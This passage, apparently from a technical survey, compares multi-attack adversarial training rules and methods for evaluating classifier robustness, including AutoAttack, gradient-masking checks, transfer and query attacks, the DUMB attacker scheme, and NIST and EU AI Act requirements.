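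On CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues' multi steepest descent reached 47.0% union accuracy against ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, compared with 40.6% for the average rule and 34.9% for the worst-source rule. On handwritten digits it reached 58.4%, and the worst-source rule did better than the average rule, with 42.1% against 34.9%. They also found the two older rules hard to tune; on digits, the worst-source rule exceeded 40% in only a tenth of the configurations they tried.

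Croce and Hein later compared the rules again on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. With each rule, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network for three passes through the data. E-AT is their own method. The time is for one pass of fine-tuning.

| Rule | Clean accuracy, from scratch (%) | Union accuracy, from scratch (%) | Union accuracy, fine-tuned (%) | Time per pass (seconds) |
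|---|---|---|---|---|
| One norm at random | 83.9 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 161 |
| Average | 84.6 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 479 |
| Worst norm for each input | 80.4 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 466 |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1 | 43.9 | 42.6 | 306 |
| E-AT | 81.9 | 42.4 | 42.2 | 160 |

The worst-source rule now does as well as multi steepest descent, so much of the 12-point gap in the earlier experiment probably came from tuning. Random drawing does as well as averaging in a third of the time, as expected, because the two rules have the same average update. In training from scratch, the worst-source rule gives about four points more union accuracy than averaging and about four points less clean accuracy.

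E-AT draws either an ℓ1 or an ℓ∞ attack for each batch. It leaves out ℓ2 because robustness to the other two can also provide ℓ2 robustness. If a linear classifier resists two perturbations of an input, it also resists every point on the line between them, so resisting all ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations within these budgets protects it against ℓ2 changes of up to about 0.62, more than the 0.5 required. Deep networks are not linear, but E-AT's ℓ2 accuracy was still 66.4%, two points below the average rule's 68.4%.

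Fine-tuning also lets a defender train a large network against a new attack without repeating the original training run. Three passes of E-AT raised the union accuracy of one very large ℓ∞-trained network from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 65.6% to 54.3%. On ImageNet, a single pass raised the union accuracy of a ResNet-50 from zero to 21.7%.

More recent work mixes many more attacks. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned networks on 21 kinds, including fog, blur and elastic distortion as well as the three norms. Their method, CAS, draws one attack per batch with probability proportional to

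wᵢ · [ exp(a · Rᵢ) + √(2 ln N / Nᵢ) ]

where wᵢ is the importance that the defender gives to attack i, Nᵢ counts how often the method has drawn it, and N is the total number of draws. The reward Rᵢ is high if the loss on attack i has recently been falling, or if the losses on other attacks fell while training used attack i. The constant a sets how strongly the reward counts, and the square root favours attacks that the method has rarely drawn. CAS thus gives weight to attacks on which training is making progress, which avoids the problem of following a high loss that cannot fall.

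CAS was only slightly more accurate than random drawing. On CIFAR-10, weighted average robust accuracy was 51.8% for CAS, 51.4% for random drawing and 51.5% for the average rule, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. On SVHN, a set of street photographs of house numbers, it was 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.3%. CAS took about 2,400 seconds, almost the same as random drawing, while the average rule took 47,000. A method that computes every attack's gradient and removes the conflicting parts had the best CIFAR-10 result, 52.1%, but was as slow as the average rule. These accuracies are all averages over attacks, so they do not measure how often at least one of the 21 attacks succeeds.

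*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports union accuracy for a mixture of ℓ2 attacks and small spatial distortions. The average rule reached 73.7% in 3.6 hours, the worst-source rule reached 75.6% in 3.5 hours, and random drawing reached 73.6% in 2.6 hours. The worst-source rule also had slightly higher clean accuracy than the average rule in this experiment, so it does not always reduce clean accuracy.

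### Which results apply to transferred examples

The impossibility proof does not apply when the white-box and transferred examples in the mixture have the same perturbation budget, because a classifier that resists every perturbation within that budget resists both kinds of example. Any conflict between the two sources must come from weak attacks, limited data or a network too small for the task. The proof could apply if the transferred examples used a different budget, such as one that allows large changes to a few pixels.

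Random drawing and averaging should perform similarly here too, because their similarity follows from the objective rather than from the norms. PubDef provides direct evidence for transferred examples, since random drawing was among its best rules on CIFAR-10. Random drawing saves less time when the surrogates' examples are static. In the first table, averaging takes about three times as long as random drawing. If all four sources were ten-step white-box attacks, averaging would take nearly four times as long (45 pairs of passes instead of 12), and the gap would grow with each new attack.

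In a mixture of white-box and transferred examples, the worst-source rule would seldom train on transferred examples when the white-box attack is good, because such an attack usually does more damage, as it did to the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. On the one-step-trained Inception v3, however, transferred examples did more damage, so the rule would have chosen them often. The rule would therefore switch towards transferred examples when the white-box gradients become misleading. A defender could log how often this happens to check for gradient masking during training, with little extra computation.

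Multi steepest descent has no direct equivalent for this mixture, because a transferred example is static and has no steps for the defender to compare. The nearest equivalent might be to start the white-box attack from a transferred example instead of a random point, but none of these experiments tested that.

The geometric argument behind E-AT is also unreliable for surrogates. On the three-feature intrusion detector, attacks computed on each of two surrogates failed at ε = 0.3, but an attack computed from their averaged gradients succeeded. Its perturbation, (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3), does not lie between the two that failed, (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3) and (−0.3, 0.3, 0.3). Training on attacks from each surrogate separately therefore doesn't guarantee protection against an attack on both together, even for a linear classifier.

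These experiments and those on ensemble adversarial training and PubDef don't show what share of white-box examples is best, because none of them varied only that share.

### The cost of more sources

Adding sources can make a classifier more robust to attacks outside the mixture. Croce and Hein tested larger CIFAR-10 networks on eight attacks not used in training, including patches, frames, fog and snow. The best network trained on a single norm withstood all eight on 8.6% of images, and the E-AT network did so on 15.9%. At least one attack still succeeded against the E-AT network on about 84% of images.

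Adding sources may lower clean accuracy, which fell by about a point when PubDef went from 4 sources to 24. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the choice of rule affected clean accuracy more than the number of norms did. Clean accuracy was 84.0% with ℓ∞ training alone, 84.6% with the average rule, and 80.4% with the worst-source rule.

A larger network can help, but limited capacity explains only part of the problem. Tramèr and Boneh trained CIFAR-10 networks that reached 100% accuracy on their training data but still fell short on new images. They suggest that the networks memorised examples because they could not learn features robust to both attacks. If so, more varied training data might help more than additional parameters. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) still describes the gains from training on several threats as limited, and considers larger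 networks and ensembles too resource-intensive for practical use.

Training on one source can also reduce robustness to another. In the 2025 experiment with spatial distortions, a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks had 49% accuracy under an unfamiliar colour-changing attack. Adding spatial distortions to the training lowered this to between 28% and 31%, depending on the rule. Wang, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on one attack at a time and measured the effect on robustness to the others. Training on norm-bounded attacks helped against most of the other attacks, but training on most of those others reduced robustness to norm-bounded attacks. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the effect was negative. They attribute this to the network's weights drifting too far during a run of updates on one attack, which is a reason to switch sources every batch rather than train on them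 one after another.

Tramèr and Boneh found a kind of crowding out on handwritten digits that is harder to detect. Their networks learned to ignore small pixel values, which defends well against ℓ∞ attacks because most pixels in these images are black. But this also made the gradient zero for those pixels, so gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks could not find the larger changes that would work. The networks appeared to resist attacks in all three norms, but gradient-free attacks reduced accuracy to about 50%. Static transferred examples might help with this case of gradient masking too.

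*RAMP* (2024) is meant to preserve a network's existing robustness when a new attack is added to training. During fine-tuning, it penalises differences between the network's outputs under the old and new attacks, so that images the network already classifies correctly under one norm stay correct under the other. A defender could apply the same penalty to white-box and transferred versions of an image. But adversarial logit pairing used a similar penalty, and its apparent robustness did not survive a stronger attack, so the defender would need to evaluate the classifier against strong white-box and transferred attacks.

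## Measuring robustness to both kinds of attack

A successful attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable, but a failed attack may only mean that the attack was weak. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) note in *RobustBlack* that computing the true figure exactly is generally intractable. A defender can only lower the bound by attacking the finished classifier in several ways, because each kind of attack exposes errors that the others miss.

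### Fixing the threat model

The defender first states what the classifier should withstand. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, recommend a falsifiable claim that specifies the accuracy, the perturbation budget and the attacker's knowledge. A classifier trained on both white-box and transferred examples needs at least two such claims, one for white-box attackers and one for attackers who use surrogate models. Stating both helps the defender avoid testing one claim and asserting the other. PubDef, for example, resists attacks transferred from public models but not attacks by someone who has its weights.

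"Black-box" is too vague for the second claim. After surveying 164 attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, sorted them by four properties:

- whether the attacker can try inputs on the target and adjust them
- whether the target returns only a label, a few top scores or all its scores
- how closely the attacker's data resemble the target's training data
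- how much data the attacker has

They found no attacks designed for an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic case. Most transfer tests instead use surrogates trained on the target's own dataset, an advantage many real attackers would lack.

Athalye and colleagues think a credible threat model should give the attacker at least the architecture and the training algorithm, and allow queries. They also reject limits on the attacker's computation. If an attack on one classifier takes ten seconds and the same attack on another takes one, the extra time does not make the first more robust.

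### White-box attacks with AutoAttack

The next step is to attack the finished classifier through its own weights. This catches a classifier that resists the examples it was trained on but not new ones. An ordinary PGD test can miss such a failure if the tester chooses an unsuitable step size or loss. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

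| Part | How it searches | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | PGD with an automatic step size, on the ordinary loss | Overestimates from a poor step size |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | The same search with a different loss, towards nine wrong classes in turn | Gradients that vanish because the classifier is overconfident |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes | Adversarial examples missed by maximising a loss |
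| Square | Changes random square patches and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries | Gradients that mislead the other three |

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the search has stalled, then restarts from the best point found so far. This lets it explore the whole budget before refining the result.

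The second loss addresses a weakness of the ordinary one, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 1,000 changes none of its labels, but it can make the computed gradient exactly zero and stop PGD. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant doesn't change the ratio, which is positive only if the predicted label is wrong. In Croce and Hein's tests, one defended CIFAR-10 network had 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE and 0% under APGD-DLR.

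The DLR loss needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs four, so an intrusion detector that chooses only between "normal" and "hostile" can't use it unchanged. The defender could use the difference between the two raw scores as the attack's loss. This also avoids the vanishing gradient, but multiplying the scores by a constant would still change the size of the loss.

AutoAttack succeeds on an input if any of its four attacks fools the model. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 deterministic defended models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reported that one training method had 51.3% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack. A network trained on FGSM examples at 8/255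 had 84.9% clean accuracy and 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### How reliable AutoAttack is

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test. It is still the standard tool on RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), but other attacks have since found adversarial examples that it misses. Liu, Peng and Tang built a suite of attacks in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), repeatedly adding the attack that gave the most improvement for the extra computation. The suite improved on the best evaluation known at the time for 29 of 45 leading RobustBench defences.

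The errors may be larger for less conventional defences. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites research in which even combined suites such as AutoAttack substantially overestimated the robustness of defences made up of several networks. *Auto-ART* (2026), in its literature review, calls the state of reliable evaluation "contested and evolving".

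Small changes to the test also matter when defences have similar accuracies. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and reduced the attack steps from 100 to 40, which gave accuracies about half a point above those on RobustBench. A half-point difference between two papers could therefore come entirely from their test settings.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) repeats two other criticisms, that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The first matters if the deployed system includes a detector, but a classifier that is claimed to resist every change within the budget must resist detectable changes too. Low accuracy under AutoAttack is good evidence against such a claim, while high accuracy is much weaker evidence for it, especially if the defence contains something that AutoAttack's four component attacks weren't designed to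 handle.

### Signs of gradient masking

Gradient masking often produces results that should be impossible. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some inputs, although it could replace each one with an example of another class.
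- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

These signs don't reveal every case of masking, so a classifier that shows none of them may still have misleading gradients.

If transferred examples lower accuracy more than a white-box attack does, this can be a sign that the white-box attack is too weak. This happened with thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018 that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so the encoded input changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 under its designers' white-box attack, but 67% on examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network. Athalye and colleagues then attacked the defence using the true encoding in the forward pass and a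 smooth ramp to calculate gradients, which cut accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave roughly 50%.

The defence was one of nine from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of these relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues defeated six of them completely and one partly. They left out ensemble adversarial training because its paper claimed only black-box robustness.

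PGD training was one of the two defenses that did not rely on masking. The other, cascade adversarial training, was a form of mixed training. It combined one-step examples computed on the network being trained with iterative examples computed beforehand on another network. At ε = 0.015, cascade training had 16% accuracy under a strong white-box attack, compared with over 70% for PGD training. Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower the 16% figure because the method's designers had already tested it properly. The fixed iterative examples therefore did not make up for the weak one-step white-box attack used in training.

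Gradient-free attacks can also expose masking. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, so small input changes cause sudden jumps in the network's output. In Croce and Hein's tests, the best of the three gradient attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.3%, while the gradient-free Square attack reduced it to 20.4%. FAB did not fool it on any image. On handwritten digits, Square did at least as well as every other part of AutoAttack on all nine defended networks.

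### Designing an adaptive attack

An adaptive attack exposes failures that a fixed suite was not designed to find. Athalye and colleagues used one on a classifier that randomly resizes and pads each image, a defense that placed second in the NIPS 2017 competition. Its designers had tested it against a small set of fixed random patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy, calling a wider attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random patterns and reduced accuracy to zero at ε = 0.031.

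By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field, but it does show that sincere attempts at testing often miss attacks that work.

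Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack written for an earlier defence. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the ones they replaced. Most used ordinary gradient descent with a better-chosen loss. In some of the original tests, even maximising the loss did not guarantee a wrong label, so running the attack for longer could not have helped. The 2020 study also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training was too weak.

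Earlier work concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has since tested whether language models can write them. Several models reduced one defended classifier's accuracy from 92.7% to below 1%, but three attempts by different systems failed to lower another's from 78.2%. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. For now, the benchmark supports using language models to look for additional attacks, but their failure to find one is not proof of robustness.

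A mixed-trained classifier is usually an ordinary network, so an adaptive attack on it can stay close to PGD. The attacker can start from examples built on the training surrogates as well as from random points, target each wrong class in turn, and try perturbation budgets above and below the one used in training. An attacker without the weights can build examples on models unlike the training surrogates, or on several of those surrogates at once.

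A checklist can help find omissions, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that completing its own list is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. The defender should publish code and weights if this is safe, so that evaluators don't have to rebuild the defence. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as testing them.

### Why saved adversarial examples are not enough

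A defender may save the inputs that fooled a classifier, retrain it, and test it on those inputs again. This test can reveal that retraining fixed none of the earlier errors. It does not measure white-box robustness, because a white-box attacker would compute new examples using the new weights. Against the retrained classifier, the saved inputs are transfer attacks, with the old version as the surrogate.

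The intrusion detector with weights (2, −1, 1) gives a hostile connection with features (0.5, 0.4, 0.3) a score of 0.9. At ε = 0.3, the white-box attack changes the features to (0.2, 0.7, 0), which score −0.3 and pass as normal. Suppose that retraining changes the weights to (1, 1, −1). The first adversarial example now scores 0.9, so the detector flags it and appears to be fixed. But a new attack on the retrained detector lowers the first two features and raises the third, giving (0.2, 0.1, 0.6), which scores −0.3, the same as the first attack scored on the original detector.

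If the classifier was also trained on the saved examples, testing it on them is even weaker evidence about other attacks. Otherwise, they remain useful for checking whether an attacker with a copy of the old version could fool the new one. But every change to the classifier needs a new white-box and adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues liken the final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data, done after development has finished.

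### Transfer attacks from held-out surrogates

Testing on attacks from surrogate models left out of training can show whether a classifier has learned to resist only attacks from particular models rather than perturbations in general. The held-out models should differ from the training surrogates in training method as well as architecture, because PubDef did worst against attacks from models trained in ways that its source models did not cover.

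At least one surrogate should be adversarially trained, because attacks built on undefended surrogates can transfer poorly to robust models, and a defender who tests only with those attacks could overestimate a model's robustness. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255. LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, fooled a standard model 87.4% of the time but an adversarially trained model from 2020 only 2.2%. Using robust models as surrogates raised success rates by an average of 6.5 percentage points across attacks and targets. Against the most robust targets, the success rate of one attack that combines several surrogates with queries rose from 1.3% to 12.6%.

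Djilani and colleagues suggest that white-box robustness can serve as a proxy for black-box robustness, which seems reasonable for the adversarially trained networks they examined. PubDef shows that black-box robustness cannot serve as a proxy for white-box robustness.

The attacks also need a fair amount of time to run. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after the same number of steps, often 10, or 40 when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Suya and colleagues instead gave each attack 30 minutes per batch. The MIDI-FGSM attack seemed slightly worse than SMI-FGSM after 100 steps, but it ran nearly twice as fast and did better in the same time. Its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% with enough steps, and it still finished before a slower attack could complete 40.

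It is hard to know how many steps to run a transfer attack, because success on the surrogate doesn't predict success on the target. Suya and colleagues found that attacks fooled the surrogates almost immediately but kept improving against the target long afterwards. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, however, success peaked after about ten steps while the loss on the surrogates continued to rise. A real attacker can find that peak only by querying the target, but a defender can measure it and should report accuracy at the most damaging step as well as at the last one.

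Suya and colleagues also recommend targeted attacks, smaller budgets and adversarially trained targets, because nearly every attack succeeds in easier settings. Against an adversarially trained target, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 points. All of these experiments used image classifiers, so the ranking of attacks may not carry over to network traffic or power measurements.

### Query attacks

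A query attack needs neither the target's gradients nor a similar surrogate, so it can find weaknesses that both earlier tests miss. AutoAttack already includes one query attack, Square, but the defender should also run a query test with the same outputs, random noise and query limits as the deployed system.

If the system returns only labels, the tester needs a label-only attack. Such attacks are slower, but they are sometimes the right test even for systems that return more than labels. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square attack to use the top score as well as the label. Their version beat the previous attack for that setting, but a label-only attack did better for most of the test. An attacker can ignore extra information, so the defender should also test with attacks that need less information than the system returns.

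Combining transfer and query attacks can make a query limit much less protective. Suya and colleagues gave three attacks access to the same four surrogates, although plain Square did not use them:

| Attack | Success rate (%) | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 100 | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF, which uses surrogate gradients to guide its queries | 97.7 | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square on the inputs that remain | 100 | 117 |

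The third attack uses only existing methods but needs about a twentieth of the queries that Square alone needs. An operator who set a query limit from the first row would greatly overestimate the protection it gives. The average is also misleading for inputs that transfer immediately, since one submission may be enough for them.

Evaluations should report accuracy at several levels of attacker knowledge, because protection may disappear gradually or all at once as the attacker learns more. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) did this for nine defences, varying the strength of an attacker who adapts to the defence without seeing its weights.

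### Scoring ten attacked inputs

Suppose that a classifier labels ten inputs correctly before any attack. A white-box attack then fools it on inputs 1 to 4, one transfer attack on inputs 3 to 5, and another on input 6. The same results give three different success rates:

| Score | Success rate (%) | Attacker it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the three attacks | 27 | One who picks an attack at random |
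| Best single attack | 40 | One who uses the same attack on every input |
| At least one attack succeeds | 60 | One who can use the best attack for each input |

Adding a fourth attack that never fools the classifier lowers the average to 20%, although the classifier is no safer. The other two scores stay the same. The average is therefore a poor measure for a safety claim, because a tester can improve it by adding weak attacks.

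Athalye and colleagues recommend choosing the best attack for each input before averaging over inputs, which gives the 60%. AutoAttack does the same. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also reports this kind of worst-case score, combining predictions on clean images with those under four attacks.

The white-box attack fails on inputs 5 and 6, where a transfer attack succeeds. A white-box attacker could also submit the transferred versions, so the classifier's white-box robust accuracy is at most 40%, not the 60% suggested by the white-box attack alone. These two inputs are also a reason to check for gradient masking. An attacker with only the two surrogates could fool at most four inputs, or three if they used the same attack on every input. The figures for this surrogate-only attacker belong in a separate row of the results because they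 measure robustness to a different attacker.

The denominator can also change the score. If the classifier had already mislabelled input 10 before the attacks, it would label only three of the ten inputs correctly afterwards, a robust accuracy of 30%. The attacks would have caused six new errors, which is 60% of all inputs but 67% of the nine originally labelled correctly. Djilani and colleagues count any change of label as a successful attack, so their measure could include an attack that corrected a mistake.

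A safety-critical classifier needs separate scores for missed dangers and false alarms. Percentages based on ten inputs are very uncertain, so a real test needs many more.

### What NIST and the EU AI Act require

NIST's current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives developers common terms for attacks and defences, and is meant to inform later standards and practice guides. According to the National Law Review's *NIST Finalizes Cyber Attack Guidance for Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy is aimed mainly at people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. The guidance is voluntary and sets no test or minimum robust accuracy. Developers can use its terms to state a threat model, but complying with it is not evidence that a classifier is robust.

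Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. The article does not specify a perturbation budget, an attack suite or a pass mark. It calls for the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so more specific tests may come through technical standards.

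The Act treats safety-critical classifiers differently depending on their use. A fault classifier could be high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of electricity. The Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity from that category, an exclusion that probably covers many intrusion detectors. Cars come under separate vehicle rules, and Article 15 does not apply directly to their sign readers, although future vehicle rules must take its requirements into account.

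The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

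## What mixed training gives against attackers with different knowledge

Adding transferred examples to white-box training is worthwhile only if they provide protection that white-box training alone doesn't. How much extra protection they can provide depends on what the attacker knows and which surrogate models he can get.

### White-box training against black-box attacks

Djilani and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers with the same ResNet-50 architecture, one trained normally and the other on white-box examples. They attacked both on 5,000 images at ε = 4/255, using four query attacks and nine transfer attacks with undefended surrogates. Eleven of the thirteen attacks fooled the normally trained classifier more than 40% of the time, but none fooled the adversarially trained one more than 17% of the time.

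They then attacked nine defended networks from RobustBench. The table gives the percentage success rates for three of these, with AutoAttack's white-box results for comparison. BASES and TREMBA combine surrogates with queries to the target. BASES uses the target's outputs to adjust the weight of each surrogate, and TREMBA uses them to guide a generator trained on surrogates.

| Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | Swin-L |
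|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 50.5 | 43.8 | 26.0 |
| Strongest of ten transfer attacks | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| BASES (surrogates and queries) | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | 4.1 | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| SignFlip (queries, labels only) | 4.6 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Square (queries, scores) | 20.6 | 16.1 | 8.7 |

Transfer attacks from undefended surrogates almost never fool these networks, so training on examples from such surrogates could lower the success rate by three percentage points at most. Running the transfer attacks for five times as many steps raised their success rate by only about three points. Square does much better because it searches by querying the target. At ε = 16/255, only Square, SignFlip and TREMBA fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more than 20% of the time.

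Transferred examples might help more with one of the nine defences, which combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to keep clean accuracy high. It ranked second on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, yet seven of the black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much older networks with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that these attacks, built on ordinary surrogates, worked against the defence's ordinary network. White-box robustness is therefore a less reliable guide to black-box robustness when part of the classifier has had no adversarial training.

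### Sorting attackers by what they share with the defender

The surrogates in these tests used the same ImageNet training data as the targets. Real attackers may have to collect their own data, as Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, found when they tried to test the commercial models of large IT companies. They did not know what training data, architecture or class proportions to use for a surrogate.

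The DUMB scheme classifies attackers by whether the surrogate matches the target in dataset source, model architecture and class balance, which gives eight cases. In C1 all three match, which the scheme treats as a white-box attack, and in C8 none do.

They tested the scheme on three binary classification tasks: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task, they collected one dataset from Bing and another from Google. They trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11) on each dataset at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80. This gave 24 networks per task, each of which served as both surrogate and target. They used seven computed attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and six simple edits that need no model, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square.

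The attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and most had little success when the architectures differed. Simple image edits beat the computed attacks in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task, most often with mismatched architectures. An attacker who knows little about the target may therefore do better by degrading the image than by computing a perturbation on a surrogate with a different architecture.

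Class balance also affected which error an attacker could cause. If the target was trained on few examples of one class, attackers could easily make it mislabel that class but found it very hard to make it mislabel the other. Alecci and colleagues point out that malware datasets are often heavily imbalanced. An attacker might therefore find it easier to make a detector trained on few malicious examples miss an attack than raise a false alarm.

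This experiment allowed large edits and perturbations. The search for the best attack settings allowed ε up to 0.3 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, about nineteen times the 4/255 budget in the ImageNet tests, so the two sets of success rates are not comparable.

### Nine training strategies in the eight cases

Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, extended the scheme to defended networks. For each task they trained the 24 undefended networks again in nine different ways, always from scratch on 80% clean and 20% altered images. Three strategies used only noise or other simple edits. The other six used adversarial examples:

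- FGSM examples
- PGD examples
- both FGSM and PGD examples
- FGSM and PGD examples computed on other architectures (the surrogate strategy)
- FGSM examples with a budget that grows during training (the curriculum strategy)
- examples with a growing budget, recomputed on the network as it trains (the adaptive strategy)

Only the adaptive strategy uses white-box examples in the sense of PGD training; the others use static examples. No strategy combines white-box examples with transferred ones, so the experiment can compare the components of mixed training but does not test mixed training itself.

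To measure the benefit, Marchiori and colleagues use the attack mitigation rate:

mitigation = (success without defence − success with defence) / success without defence

If training lowers an attack's success rate from 50% to 20%, the mitigation rate is 60%. If it raises the success rate from 2% to 3%, the mitigation rate is −50%, although the attack fools the classifier on only one more image in a hundred.

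Adaptive training gave the best overall protection, with mitigation of up to 96.7% on the bicycle task. The curriculum and surrogate strategies also did well. Most strategies changed the score on clean images by less than 0.2% on average, but combining FGSM and PGD examples lowered it by 4.3%. In 20.5% of all comparisons, the defended network was easier to fool than the undefended one.

The table shows how these failures were distributed. For any one target, some cases include more surrogates than others, because there are more ways to differ from the target than to match it. The last column gives an estimated failure rate for each case, corrected for this difference by assuming that every surrogate contributed the same number of comparisons.

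| Case | Dataset | Architecture | Balance | Surrogates (of 24) | Share of all failures (%) | Estimated failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | same | same | same | 1 | 1.6 | 8 |
| C2 | same | same | different | 3 | 7.5 | 12 |
| C3 | same | different | same | 2 | 10.8 | 27 |
| C4 | same | different | different | 6 | 32.0 | 26 |
| C5 | different | same | same | 1 | 2.2 | 11 |
| C6 | different | same | different | 3 | 7.4 | 12 |
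| C7 | different | different | same | 2 | 9.8 | 24 |
| C8 | different | different | different | 6 | 28.7 | 24 |

Adversarial training has a failure rate of 8% to 12% when the attacker's and defender's architectures match and 24% to 27% when they differ, while the dataset and class balance make little difference. Marchiori and colleagues conclude instead that it fails mainly when attacker and defender differ in several ways, because they report the highest failure rates for C4 and C8. But their figures are shares of all failures, and C4 and C8 each contain a quarter of the surrogates. After correcting for the number of surrogates, C3, where only the architecture differs, has as high a failure rate as C4.

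The figure of 20.5% makes adversarial training look more harmful against attackers with a different architecture than it was. Their attacks seldom worked on the undefended network, so a handful of extra errors could produce a very negative mitigation rate. Nearly three quarters of the failures involved attacks that had fooled that network less than 20% of the time. Attacks that had succeeded more than 60% of the time accounted for only 3% of failures, and in those the average mitigation rate was no worse than −5%.

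The surrogate strategy accounted for 8.1% of the failures, compared with 9.1% for PGD examples, 10.0% for FGSM and PGD combined, and 14.7% for FGSM alone. These shares are comparable because each strategy went through the same tests. Only the curriculum strategy had a lower share, at 7.4%. Adaptive training accounted for 12.6%, and its failures were the most severe, although it was the best strategy against strong attacks. These results are some evidence that transferred examples make protection more consistent, but not that they make it stronger.

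All the computed attacks used undefended networks as surrogates. Even in C1, the attacker has only the target's undefended counterpart, so C1 is no longer a white-box attack once the defender has retrained the network. Good results in C1 may only mean that the network recognises examples similar to those it trained on.

### Five deepfake detectors

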